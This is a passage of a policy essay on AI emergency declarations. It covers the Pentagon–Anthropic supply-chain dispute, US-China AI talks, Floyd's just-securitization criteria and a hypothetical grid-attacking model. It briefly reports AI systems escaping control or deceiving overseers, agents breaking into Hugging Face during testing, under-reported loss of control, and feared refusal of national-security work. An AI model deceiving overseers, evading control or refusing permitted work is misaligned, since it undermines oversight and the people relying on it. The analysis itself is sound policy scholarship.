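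Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change between Biden's policy and the new national security memorandum on AI, since both presidents wanted humans in the chain of command to remain accountable. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to follow its own rules. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) is harsher, saying the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights. Even when a president promises to use AI lawfully, outsiders may be unable to check, especially if part of the policy is classified.

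### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Trump issued the memorandum during a legal fight between Anthropic and the Defense Department, which now also calls itself the Department of War. The most detailed account of the fight's origins is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

In the autumn of 2025 the department wanted to put Anthropic's model, Claude, on a Pentagon AI platform and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI would make possible. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

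Hegseth thought that a supplier should not set such limits. On 24 February he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to have no commercial dealings with the company. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

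Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, that it had demanded a role in approving operations, and that it had become hostile in the press. He later said the claim about approving operations referred to a December meeting, where Anthropic had said the Pentagon would need to call for permission for an exception to one of Anthropic's limits.

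Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or change a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, and the government did not rebut this. The court also found it hard to reconcile Michael's memo with his 4 March email to Amodei, which said, "I think we are very close here." On 27 August the court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a fair process and misused the procurement law, which Congress passed in 2010 to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems.

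Hegseth had also used another procurement law, which Anthropic challenged in a separate case in Washington. In April the appeals court there refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against the department's need for AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision a spectacular overreach, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk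 Label*.

The rulings differ partly because they concern different laws, and partly because the appeals judges gave more weight to the Pentagon's judgement. Katsas's worry makes most sense for future versions of Claude, which Anthropic could train differently. The Pentagon tests each new version before using it, though a test might miss a hidden tendency to refuse. At the hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao also stressed that AI models are unpredictable. Unpredictability is a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, since the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other companies' models.

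For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

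The Pentagon can choose its suppliers, and dropping one that won't accept its terms is ordinary procurement. Hegseth's order to contractors went much further. It would have barred a firm that made parts for fighter jets from using Claude to run its payroll. Anthropic told the court in Washington that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Its agreement with the Pentagon had been worth up to $200 million over two years, so most of the pressure would have come from losing other customers. The California court found no legal basis for this wider boycott.

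All of this happened without a president declaring AI an emergency. Trump described a company's terms of service as the threat, rather than the technology itself. But the case does show that war can have some of the same effects as a declaration, since judges may be reluctant to overrule the Pentagon during a war. Declaring an emergency over AI might make them reluctant in peacetime too.

### Does talk of security weaken safety rules?

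Fear of a rival can also change the rules for civilian AI without putting the military in charge. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues that companies and politicians use the race with China as a reason to remove safety rules, which Abiri calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". This sacrifice makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow innovation, and racing without them makes the country safer. Abiri rejects all three assumptions.

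There is good evidence that people make this argument. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but Congress did not enact it. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry. It is harder to show that talk of China caused the deregulation. Vance's warning was also about business, and companies that oppose regulation have many other arguments against it.

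Abiri's best evidence against a lasting lead is that the gap in test scores between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. In the two-government example, a short-lived lead makes leading alone less valuable. But test scores are weak evidence about secret military systems, and Leopold Aschenbrenner and others think that even a lead of months could be decisive once AI speeds up its own development.

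Abiri acknowledges that much of the research on how regulation affects innovation concerns environmental rules. One review Abiri cites found that these rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. This is some reason to doubt that every safety rule is a heavy burden, but it doesn't justify Abiri's claim that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD". A rule that delayed a new AI model by six months could cost its developer far more than a typical pollution limit costs a carmaker.

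Security language can justify new controls as well as fewer rules, which complicates the argument. In June 2026, the Trump administration cited security concerns to arrange reviews of new models and to cut off access to two of them. But these controls focused on hackers and foreigners, and did little about the wider harms that Abiri wants regulators to prevent.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute make the related argument that talk of an arms race leads officials to adopt AI systems that would fail the safety standards for other military equipment. They compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed that the risk from nuclear power should not exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. Elected representatives,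 regulators and experts then debated such limits. No government has agreed on a similar limit for AI, so companies and AI safety organizations largely choose their own.

Without an agreed limit, nobody can say whether a system is safe enough, which supports part of their case. But it also makes it hard to measure whether limits have fallen, as they claim. By their own account, Starr developed his safety standards during the Cold War, so an arms race doesn't have to weaken such standards. They also blame talk of "existential" risk for speeding up adoption, yet people such as Sanders use the same warnings to demand a halt.

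The Anthropic dispute gives their argument some support. Amodei said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon answered mainly that it would use Claude lawfully, but a lawful use can still be unsafe. In a January memo, Hegseth described his approach to responsible AI as "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". Trump did ask for reliable and controllable systems in Memorandum 11, but set no maximum failure rate. This matters for civilians too because military safety standards, as Khlaaf and Myers West note, can set precedents for civilian ones.

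### What security agencies can contribute

Some parts of an AI emergency would be hard to manage without security agencies. A company may struggle to defend its model weights against a foreign intelligence service, which can bribe employees, break into suppliers and spend years on one target. The NSA studies these methods and can warn a company about an attack it could not otherwise detect. GovExec's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) reports that protecting advanced models and data centres from foreign theft was a main purpose of Memorandum 11.

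Intelligence officers can also assess threats from secret evidence, and the armed forces can move people and equipment at short notice. If an AI system were disabling power stations, waiting for a regulator to finish a public consultation would be too slow. But acting quickly is less useful when officials misunderstand the problem, and the security agency doesn't need to stay in charge after the emergency for the initial response to be fast.

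Shared fear has also sometimes led rivals to limit their weapons. After the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides in 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and joined Britain in banning nuclear tests above ground and under water. Arms control has also depended on intelligence agencies. In 1972 the two superpowers agreed to limit long-range missiles partly because each could count the other's launchers by satellite. Similarly, spies in the two-government example helped raise the chance of detection.

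AI would be harder to monitor than missile silos, which stay in place, because developers can copy a model's weights in secret and use the same chips for ordinary business. But the history weakens the idea that a security agency's involvement always leads to a race. The same agency can help a government break an agreement or check that others are keeping one, depending on what its leaders ask it to do.

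### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI twice in 2026. Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) argued that the two countries had a common interest, because people could misuse a model from either country to cause catastrophic harm anywhere. After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

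On 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold talks on AI between their governments, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. The ministry gave no date. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon afterwards that Washington had issued no similar statement.

The leaders were more specific when they met in Washington in September. Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis, but announced no major breakthroughs. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet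 by November. It is unclear whether it did.

A channel for incidents could stop one side from mistaking an accident, such as a runaway AI agent breaking into a foreign network, for an attack. It wouldn't limit what either country builds or help anyone detect a secret project. The two leaders also seemed to fear different things. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) contrasts Trump, who has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, with Xi, who has insisted that it develop under human control. They could more easily agree to keep AI away from terrorists, who threaten both governments, than to restrain themselves.

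Between the two summits, Trump renewed Biden's emergency over Chinese technology, and the September agreement still went ahead. A legal emergency aimed at a rival therefore doesn't rule out talks with it. But this emergency was an old one, and civilians managed it. Chinese officials would have more reason for alarm if a president declared a new emergency, put the Pentagon in charge and called AI a race that the United States had to win.

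## When would a declaration be justified, and how should it end?

Securitization theorists disagree about whether governments should ever set normal politics aside. Claudia Aradau argues that doing so damages democracy, Paul Roe replies that it need not, and Rita Floyd has proposed moral criteria for when it is justified. The dispute matters for AI because a dangerous model may leave too little time for ordinary procedures, but officials who gain emergency powers may be slow to give them up.

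### Does securitization harm democracy?

*Security and the democratic scene* (Aradau, 2004) contrasts democratic politics, which has slow procedures and norms that apply to everyone, with securitization, which brings speed and the exclusion of enemies. Like Wæver, Aradau wanted a way out of security politics, but she thought it had to start from the kind of politics people want. She called her goal emancipation and based it on universality and recognition. Hansen gives an example from Aradau's work on sex trafficking. People who treat trafficking as a security issue speak of "victims" or "migrants", but Aradau wanted to speak of "workers", which shifts the focus to the economy and gives the women more room to act politically.

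In *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, Roe (2012) divides Aradau's case against securitization into objections to the process, because it fast-tracks decisions, and to the outcome, because it turns some people into enemies. The Commerce Department's June directive on Anthropic's models is open to both objections, since officials issued it privately and aimed it at foreigners.

Roe answers that security has no fixed logic, so neither harm is inevitable. He developed the point in *The morality of security* (Floyd, Loader and colleagues, 2022), a symposium on a book by Floyd. On process, he notes that parliaments often pass the new laws themselves, and a parliament can also approve harmful policies after long and careful debate. On outcome, he describes three ways of dealing with a threat such as a wave of burglaries. The police can arrest the burglars, homeowners can fit alarms, or the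 town can open youth centres that teach job skills, and only the arrests treat anyone as an enemy to defeat. If an AI model helped hackers, a government could similarly withdraw the model, make power companies repair their software, or offer young hackers paid work finding flaws.

Roe shows that a government can respond to a danger without abandoning democracy, but a vote is weak protection when the people voting are frightened or rushed. In the same symposium, the legal scholar Fiona de Londras describes how, within 17 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council unanimously ordered every member state to change its criminal law to stop the financing of terrorism. Nearly all reported progress within months, and many of the resulting laws and institutions are permanent. The Council followed its own rules, but national parliaments had little choice about the result.

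### Floyd's criteria

In *The Morality of Security*, Floyd (2019) looked for a way to judge individual cases. She drew on the just war tradition, centuries of scholarship on when a war is right and how to fight it. War and securitization differ, but both involve measures that people would normally reject. Her theory covers only measures that most reasonable people would find unacceptable in ordinary times, largely because of the harm they do or risk, so Biden's limits on investment in China would hardly count.

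Unlike the Copenhagen School, Floyd asks whether a threat is real, because she thinks only a real threat can justify breaking the rules. She gives eleven criteria.

| Stage | Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Just reason | A real threat is likely enough to destroy, or change the essential character of, a political or social order, an ecosystem, a species or individuals |
| Starting | Just referent | The thing under threat meets basic human needs; people qualify in their own right |
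| Starting | Right intention | The securitizing actor sincerely means to protect what it says it is protecting |
| Starting | Proportionality | The expected good exceeds the expected harm, and only protection from this threat counts as good |
| Starting | Chance of success | Securitization is more likely to work than less harmful options |
| Conducting | Proportionality | The measures are appropriate and address only this threat |
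| Conducting | Necessity | The measures work, cause the least possible harm overall, and hurt the referent object less than giving up would |
| Conducting | Discrimination | Those who carry out the measures respect certain human rights |
| Ending | Timing | A just securitization ends once officials have neutralized the threat and any related new ones; an unjust one ends immediately |
| Ending | Action | Officials ideally announce the end, and stop both the measures and the talk of a threat at once |
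| Ending | Long-term aim | Officials repair the damage so that the issue doesn't become securitized again |

Floyd left legitimate authority, a standard requirement for a just war, out of her criteria because securitization theory allows bodies other than states to securitize. Her criteria therefore don't favour a civilian regulator over a security agency. Either could act justly, and the choice matters only if it affects, for example, how sincere the aim is or how much harm the measures do. The criminologist Ian Loader is surprised that she also has no test of whether the audience regards the response as legitimate. Floyd thinks her tests of intention and of what deserves protection already rule out leaders who securitize for their own benefit.

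In the 2019 book, a government that meets the criteria for starting securitization may securitize but does not have to. In *The Duty to Secure*, Floyd (2024) argues that securitizing can also be an obligation. While it is unclear what will work, a government has some freedom to choose its response. That freedom shrinks as evidence grows that less harmful options fail. When securitization is the last resort, a state has an overriding duty to securitize to protect the people in its territory.

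Loader doubts that officials will use such criteria in a crisis. The criteria require evidence and careful comparison, which take time, and officials who claim an emergency are arguing that there is no time. They may also deny that they are securitizing anything. The Trump administration, for instance, calls its reviews of new models voluntary, so its officials could say that rules for emergency measures don't apply to the reviews. Floyd replies that governments often have more time than they suggest. In Britain, two weeks passed between Boris Johnson's first request that people with Covid symptoms stay at home and a legally binding lockdown. She also points out that ideas from the just war tradition gave the public a way to challenge the 2003 invasion of Iraq, although leaders often misuse those ideas.

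De Londras worries instead that permanent counterterrorism laws could fall outside Floyd's tests, because Floyd deals only with exceptional measures. Floyd accepts this and says that long-term security management needs its own criteria, with more weight on public consent. The gap matters for AI because several of the measures so far, such as the NSA's reviews, have no end date and fall well short of martial law. But Floyd's criteria do suit a sudden order to shut down a model.

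### A model that can disable power grids

Suppose a company releases a model to the public and government testers then find that it can break into the software that controls power grids. In a realistic copy of a regional network, the model cuts off the electricity in eight out of ten attempts, and the person using it needs no expertise. The company disputes the results and refuses to withdraw the model. Under ordinary law, a regulator would need six weeks to force a withdrawal, because the company has a right to contest the evidence first. The president could declare an emergency and shut off public access within hours.

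The people who depend on the grid are clearly worth protecting, so the case meets the criterion of a just referent. Whether there is a just reason depends on disputed facts. A blackout of a few hours is a nuisance, but two weeks without heating, clean water or working hospitals in winter would threaten many lives. The tests show what the model can do, but officials would also need to know whether the test network resembled real ones, how quickly engineers could restore power by hand, and whether anyone with access to the model wanted to attack.

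Officials' sincerity is hard to prove, but the order itself would provide evidence. They would probably have another motive if they shut down one company's model and ignored a rival's that did equally well in the same tests, or if they used the emergency to settle an unrelated dispute with the company.

Floyd gives no formula for proportionality, but a rough calculation with invented numbers shows what it depends on. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a successful attack during the six weeks, and an attack would do $50 billion of damage, so the expected loss is $1 billion. Withdrawing the model would cost the businesses and hospitals that rely on it $300 million. If withdrawal removes 80% of the risk, it saves $800 million on average and looks worthwhile. But if attackers could easily switch to other models, withdrawal might remove only 20% and save $200 million, less than it costs. Money is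 a poor measure of lives, and nobody could know the 2% with any precision.

The chance that an order to the company would succeed depends on how it released the model. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can switch it off for everyone. If people have already downloaded the weights, the order would leave thousands of copies in use, and the government would do better to help power companies disconnect vulnerable equipment and fix the flaws.

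Even a justified declaration wouldn't permit every measure. *Just Conduct in Securitization* (Floyd, 2019) rules out measures that exceed the threat or target another issue. The president could suspend this model but could not use the emergency to halt all AI research or bar foreigners from unrelated models. If the company could reliably block attacks on grids and leave the rest of the model working, the necessity criterion would favour that over suspending the model. Officials could not jail the company's engineers without trial or read every customer's conversations.

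Now suppose a regulator could suspend the model in two days under ordinary law, with a hearing afterwards. A declaration would then gain only two days of protection instead of 42. By the same calculation, it would save about $38 million, while users would lose about $14 million over those two days. The savings still exceed the losses, but these figures leave out the harm of overriding the company's rights and making the next declaration easier. An emergency order would also be barely more likely to succeed than the regulator's. Unless officials had evidence of an imminent attack, the declaration would no longer be justified.

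The opposite change could make a declaration a duty rather than just permissible. The company might have refused a request to withdraw the model, a court might be unable to hear the case for weeks, and intelligence officers might have found a group preparing to use the model. *The Duty to Secure*, which includes a cyberattack among its hypothetical cases, implies that a government that did nothing in this situation would be failing its people. But the government would have to be sure of the evidence, which might come from an agency whose work outsiders cannot check.

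### Can officials prepare without making emergencies routine?

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, warns in *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (2026) that growing fear of catastrophic AI risks may normalize the use of emergency powers "before any actual emergency occurs". American history gives some reason for concern, since presidents have kept some emergencies going for decades. But officials can't always wait for proof of harm, which in the power-grid case would come only with a blackout. Floyd's first criterion is a compromise that allows action against a future harm if the threat is real and likely enough.

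Some researchers would rather prepare before an emergency. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for the US government, describes three hypothetical emergencies: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign theft of model weights, and users who get around a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. In the first, a new model speeds up a company's AI research tenfold. The model is close to being able to deceive the scientists who oversee it, and some employees are alarmed but don't know whom in government to tell.

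Most of their recommendations would help officials notice such a problem early. The government would regularly interview employees at leading AI companies, run a hotline with trained staff, and place auditors inside the companies, like the resident inspectors in the nuclear industry. A special unit would forecast dangerous abilities and alert national security advisers. Officials would write plans for particular emergencies, decide in advance what should trigger them, practise them in drills, and settle which agency does what.

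None of this preparation requires a presidential declaration. It could make declarations rarer, because officials who find a problem early have more time to use ordinary law. If officials publish a trigger beforehand, critics can also check a declaration against it. Preparation is therefore more compatible with Frazier's warning than it first appears. *In Event of an (AI) Emergency* (Frazier, 2024) had earlier examined how state governments could keep working after an AI emergency, and it treated the powers they would need, and for how long, as a question to settle in advance.

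Preparation has its own risks. A unit whose job is to forecast AI emergencies has reason to keep finding them, as Bigo's work on security professionals suggests. Officials may also follow a plan because it exists, even when it doesn't fit the problem. Triggers can go out of date as models improve, so someone has to keep revising them.

The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026) called for frameworks that officials could use immediately, arguing that an AI catastrophe, unlike an oil spill, "might not announce itself". It also criticized 12 leading companies for writing their own safety frameworks in 2025 without consulting the public. Chinese authorities already require pre-release safety assessments and incident reports. But according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, measures to prevent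 catastrophes during research and development remain underdeveloped. They suggest that developers commit to such measures in advance.

Lawmakers can also limit emergency powers too much. During the Covid pandemic, all 50 American governors took sweeping emergency measures, and many state legislatures then cut back the governors' powers. Schwab (2026), in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers*, calls this a shortsighted overcorrection. Legislators angry about one emergency can leave the next governor without the powers needed for an unrelated disaster.

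The law professors Elena Chachko and Katerina Linos argue that governments can sometimes use emergency powers for good ends. Schmidt and Kimbrell, in *Unlawful Actions for Good*, reply that this amounts to letting presidents use the powers unlawfully for a good cause. On the Yale legal blog Notice & Comment, Chachko and Linos answer that they proposed a test for courts to use only in stable democracies where judges review emergency measures and the measures have clear end dates. That answer is reasonable where judges are willing to question the government, but the appeals court's ruling in the Anthropic case suggests that some may not be.

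### Could incident reporting take the place of a declaration?

Mandatory incident reporting would deal with some AI dangers routinely. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a system based on American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing an advanced model, a company would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model doesn't pose an unacceptable threat. For example, the company might claim that the model can't help a non-expert find and exploit software flaws, and support this with test results.

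An incident would then be any event that weakens a claim in the case, including a near miss. The company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, even if no one had been hurt. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and get access to the model and its documents to find the cause. Afterwards, it could require every relevant company to improve its safeguards.

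In the power-grid case, the testers' results would contradict the company's claim about non-experts. The company would have to report them within a day, and the agency could start containing the problem without an emergency declaration. This is riskification, since lasting rules would handle the danger. But a report wouldn't shut down the model, so if the company refused to cooperate, the agency would need a legal power to suspend the model quickly, with a prompt appeal. Legislators who want fewer emergencies should therefore consider giving a regulator that power in advance.

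Ortega's system also has gaps. It covers models that companies have released to the public, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing. Ortega notes that companies could write similar cases for internal use. The system also depends on companies to recognize and report their own failures. California alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing far more often than it publicly disclosed, which suggests that an agency would need inspectors and penalties for companies that fail to report.

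Reporting also can't help much against a danger that develops faster than the agency can respond. It is better at preventing a second incident than at stopping the first, and a government would still need emergency powers for cases nobody foresaw.

### Four ways out of an emergency

Floyd argues that officials have a duty to end a just emergency when the danger ends. In the power-grid case, they would have to lift the order once the AI company had fixed the model or power companies had fixed the flaws. However, Floyd allows an emergency to continue while related new threats remain. A similar model might come out every few months, so a government could use this exception to keep its powers indefinitely. Officials would need to show that each new model was an actual danger and that ordinary law still couldn't deal with it.

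Ending the legal emergency doesn't guarantee a return to ordinary politics. Hansen found four forms of desecuritization in earlier research, and each would leave AI governance in a different condition.

The first is change through stabilization, which Wæver had in mind when he wrote about détente in the 1980s. He thought the East-West conflict could not be solved for the foreseeable future, but that each side might relax if it felt the other accepted its existence. For AI, the United States and China might agree not to attack each other's power grids and to discuss new models as a matter of trade and engineering. Both would keep their most powerful systems. But this approach protects existing arrangements, including bad ones, and Wæver acknowledged that critics could call it conservative. The old conflict can also return if relations worsen.

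Under replacement, one threat leaves the security agenda as another takes its place. Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran improved, for example, while northern Iraq became a security issue. A government could stop worrying about a model that attacks power grids and use the same emergency powers against foreign AI researchers. The public would be no freer, even though the original emergency was over. The political theorist Andreas Behnke thinks replacement is unavoidable because political communities need enemies. Hansen leaves open whether it is, and points to an unusual case in which Europeans treated their own violent past as the threat. Governments could treat a past AI disaster the same way, as something to avoid repeating, without making an enemy of anyone.

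Rearticulation means finding a political solution to the problem behind the emergency. Denmark and Germany fought over their border in the 19th century. After a referendum in 1920 and decades of policies to protect the minorities on each side, the border stopped being a security issue. In the power-grid case, power companies would repair their systems, AI companies would test their models for the ability to attack those systems, and a regulator would enforce the rules. People could then argue about costs and standards as they do over other products. Rearticulation comes closest to what Floyd means by repairing the damage. A new model could reopen the question, so the solution would need maintenance. Moving the issue to a different department isn't enough, since the security agencies kept their say over encryption exports after those moved to the Commerce Department.

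Silencing removes an issue from security debate by making the people it affects invisible. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, officials and aid agencies treated male fighters as a danger to the peace and paid for programmes to return them to civilian life. They described female fighters as victims or camp followers, so the women received less help. With AI, officials might classify the tests on power grids and stop mentioning them. Politicians would stop talking about an emergency, but a hospital manager couldn't find out whether to buy a backup generator. Hansen notes that this form fits the theory least well, because the issue drops out of politics instead of returning to it.

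Rearticulation is usually the best outcome for a danger that companies and regulators can fix. Change through stabilization may be more realistic between rival governments, since one dangerous model is unlikely to lead them to settle all their differences.

### What should a declaration contain?

If the government published its reasons for a declaration, that would help outsiders tell whether the danger is real or the government has another motive. In the power-grid case, the president could announce what the model can do, how often it succeeded, who ran the tests and why ordinary law was too slow. When Commerce withdrew the Fable and Mythos directive, it left other companies guessing what might trigger the next one, and published reasons would have told them.

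Publicly explaining a declaration can help attackers. Even from a vague statement that a model can disable power grids, they can learn which model to try, so the government should shut off access before announcing anything. It should keep the exact flaws secret until power companies have fixed them. In the meantime, judges and selected members of Congress could see the full evidence, and officials could set a date for publishing the rest. Most people would still have to rely on someone else's judgement for a few weeks.

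A fixed end date is meant to stop emergency powers from continuing out of habit, but it does little if the official who holds those powers can extend it, as presidents do with national emergencies. De Londras describes the same pattern at the UN, which always renews the temporary mandates of its counterterrorism bodies. An order for the power-grid case might expire after 30 days unless Congress receives new evidence that the danger remains and votes to extend it.

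That would make renewal harder, as intended, but it would also create risks. Congress might miss the vote because it was in recess or divided over something else when the 30 days ran out, and a dangerous model could then return. The company might also stall, hoping the order would lapse. Legislators could reduce these risks by promising a vote by a set day and allowing one short extension while they debate.

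Narrow measures keep an emergency from spreading to unrelated matters. Loader warns that governments often find new uses for powers they first obtained against terrorism. An order could name the dangerous ability, the models that have it and the actions officials may take. It could also forbid officials to use any information they collect for other purposes. But attackers can move to a model that the order doesn't cover, and each new order takes time. An order could instead cover any model that a test shows can disable the power grid. This would close the gap and treat companies equally, but it would also give more power to whoever designs and runs the test.

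Putting a civilian agency in charge is meant to limit secrecy and a preoccupation with foreign enemies, though the Commerce Department's conduct in June shows that it doesn't guarantee either result. In the power-grid case, the Department of Energy might run the response, and the order would define a supporting role for the NSA. The NSA could check the test results, help power companies find flaws and watch for foreign attackers, but it would have no veto over what the department published or when the order ended.

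This division of labour could slow the response, since officials would have to clear classified information before sharing it and might disagree about what it meant. The department would also need enough experts of its own to question the NSA's advice, or it would lead in name only, as NIST often did on encryption. It would have to pay those experts even in years when nothing goes wrong. The order would also have to specify who decides if the two bodies disagree during a crisis. If it gave the department the final decision while the order was in force and required the department to record the NSA's objections, Congress could later judge whether the department had chosen well.
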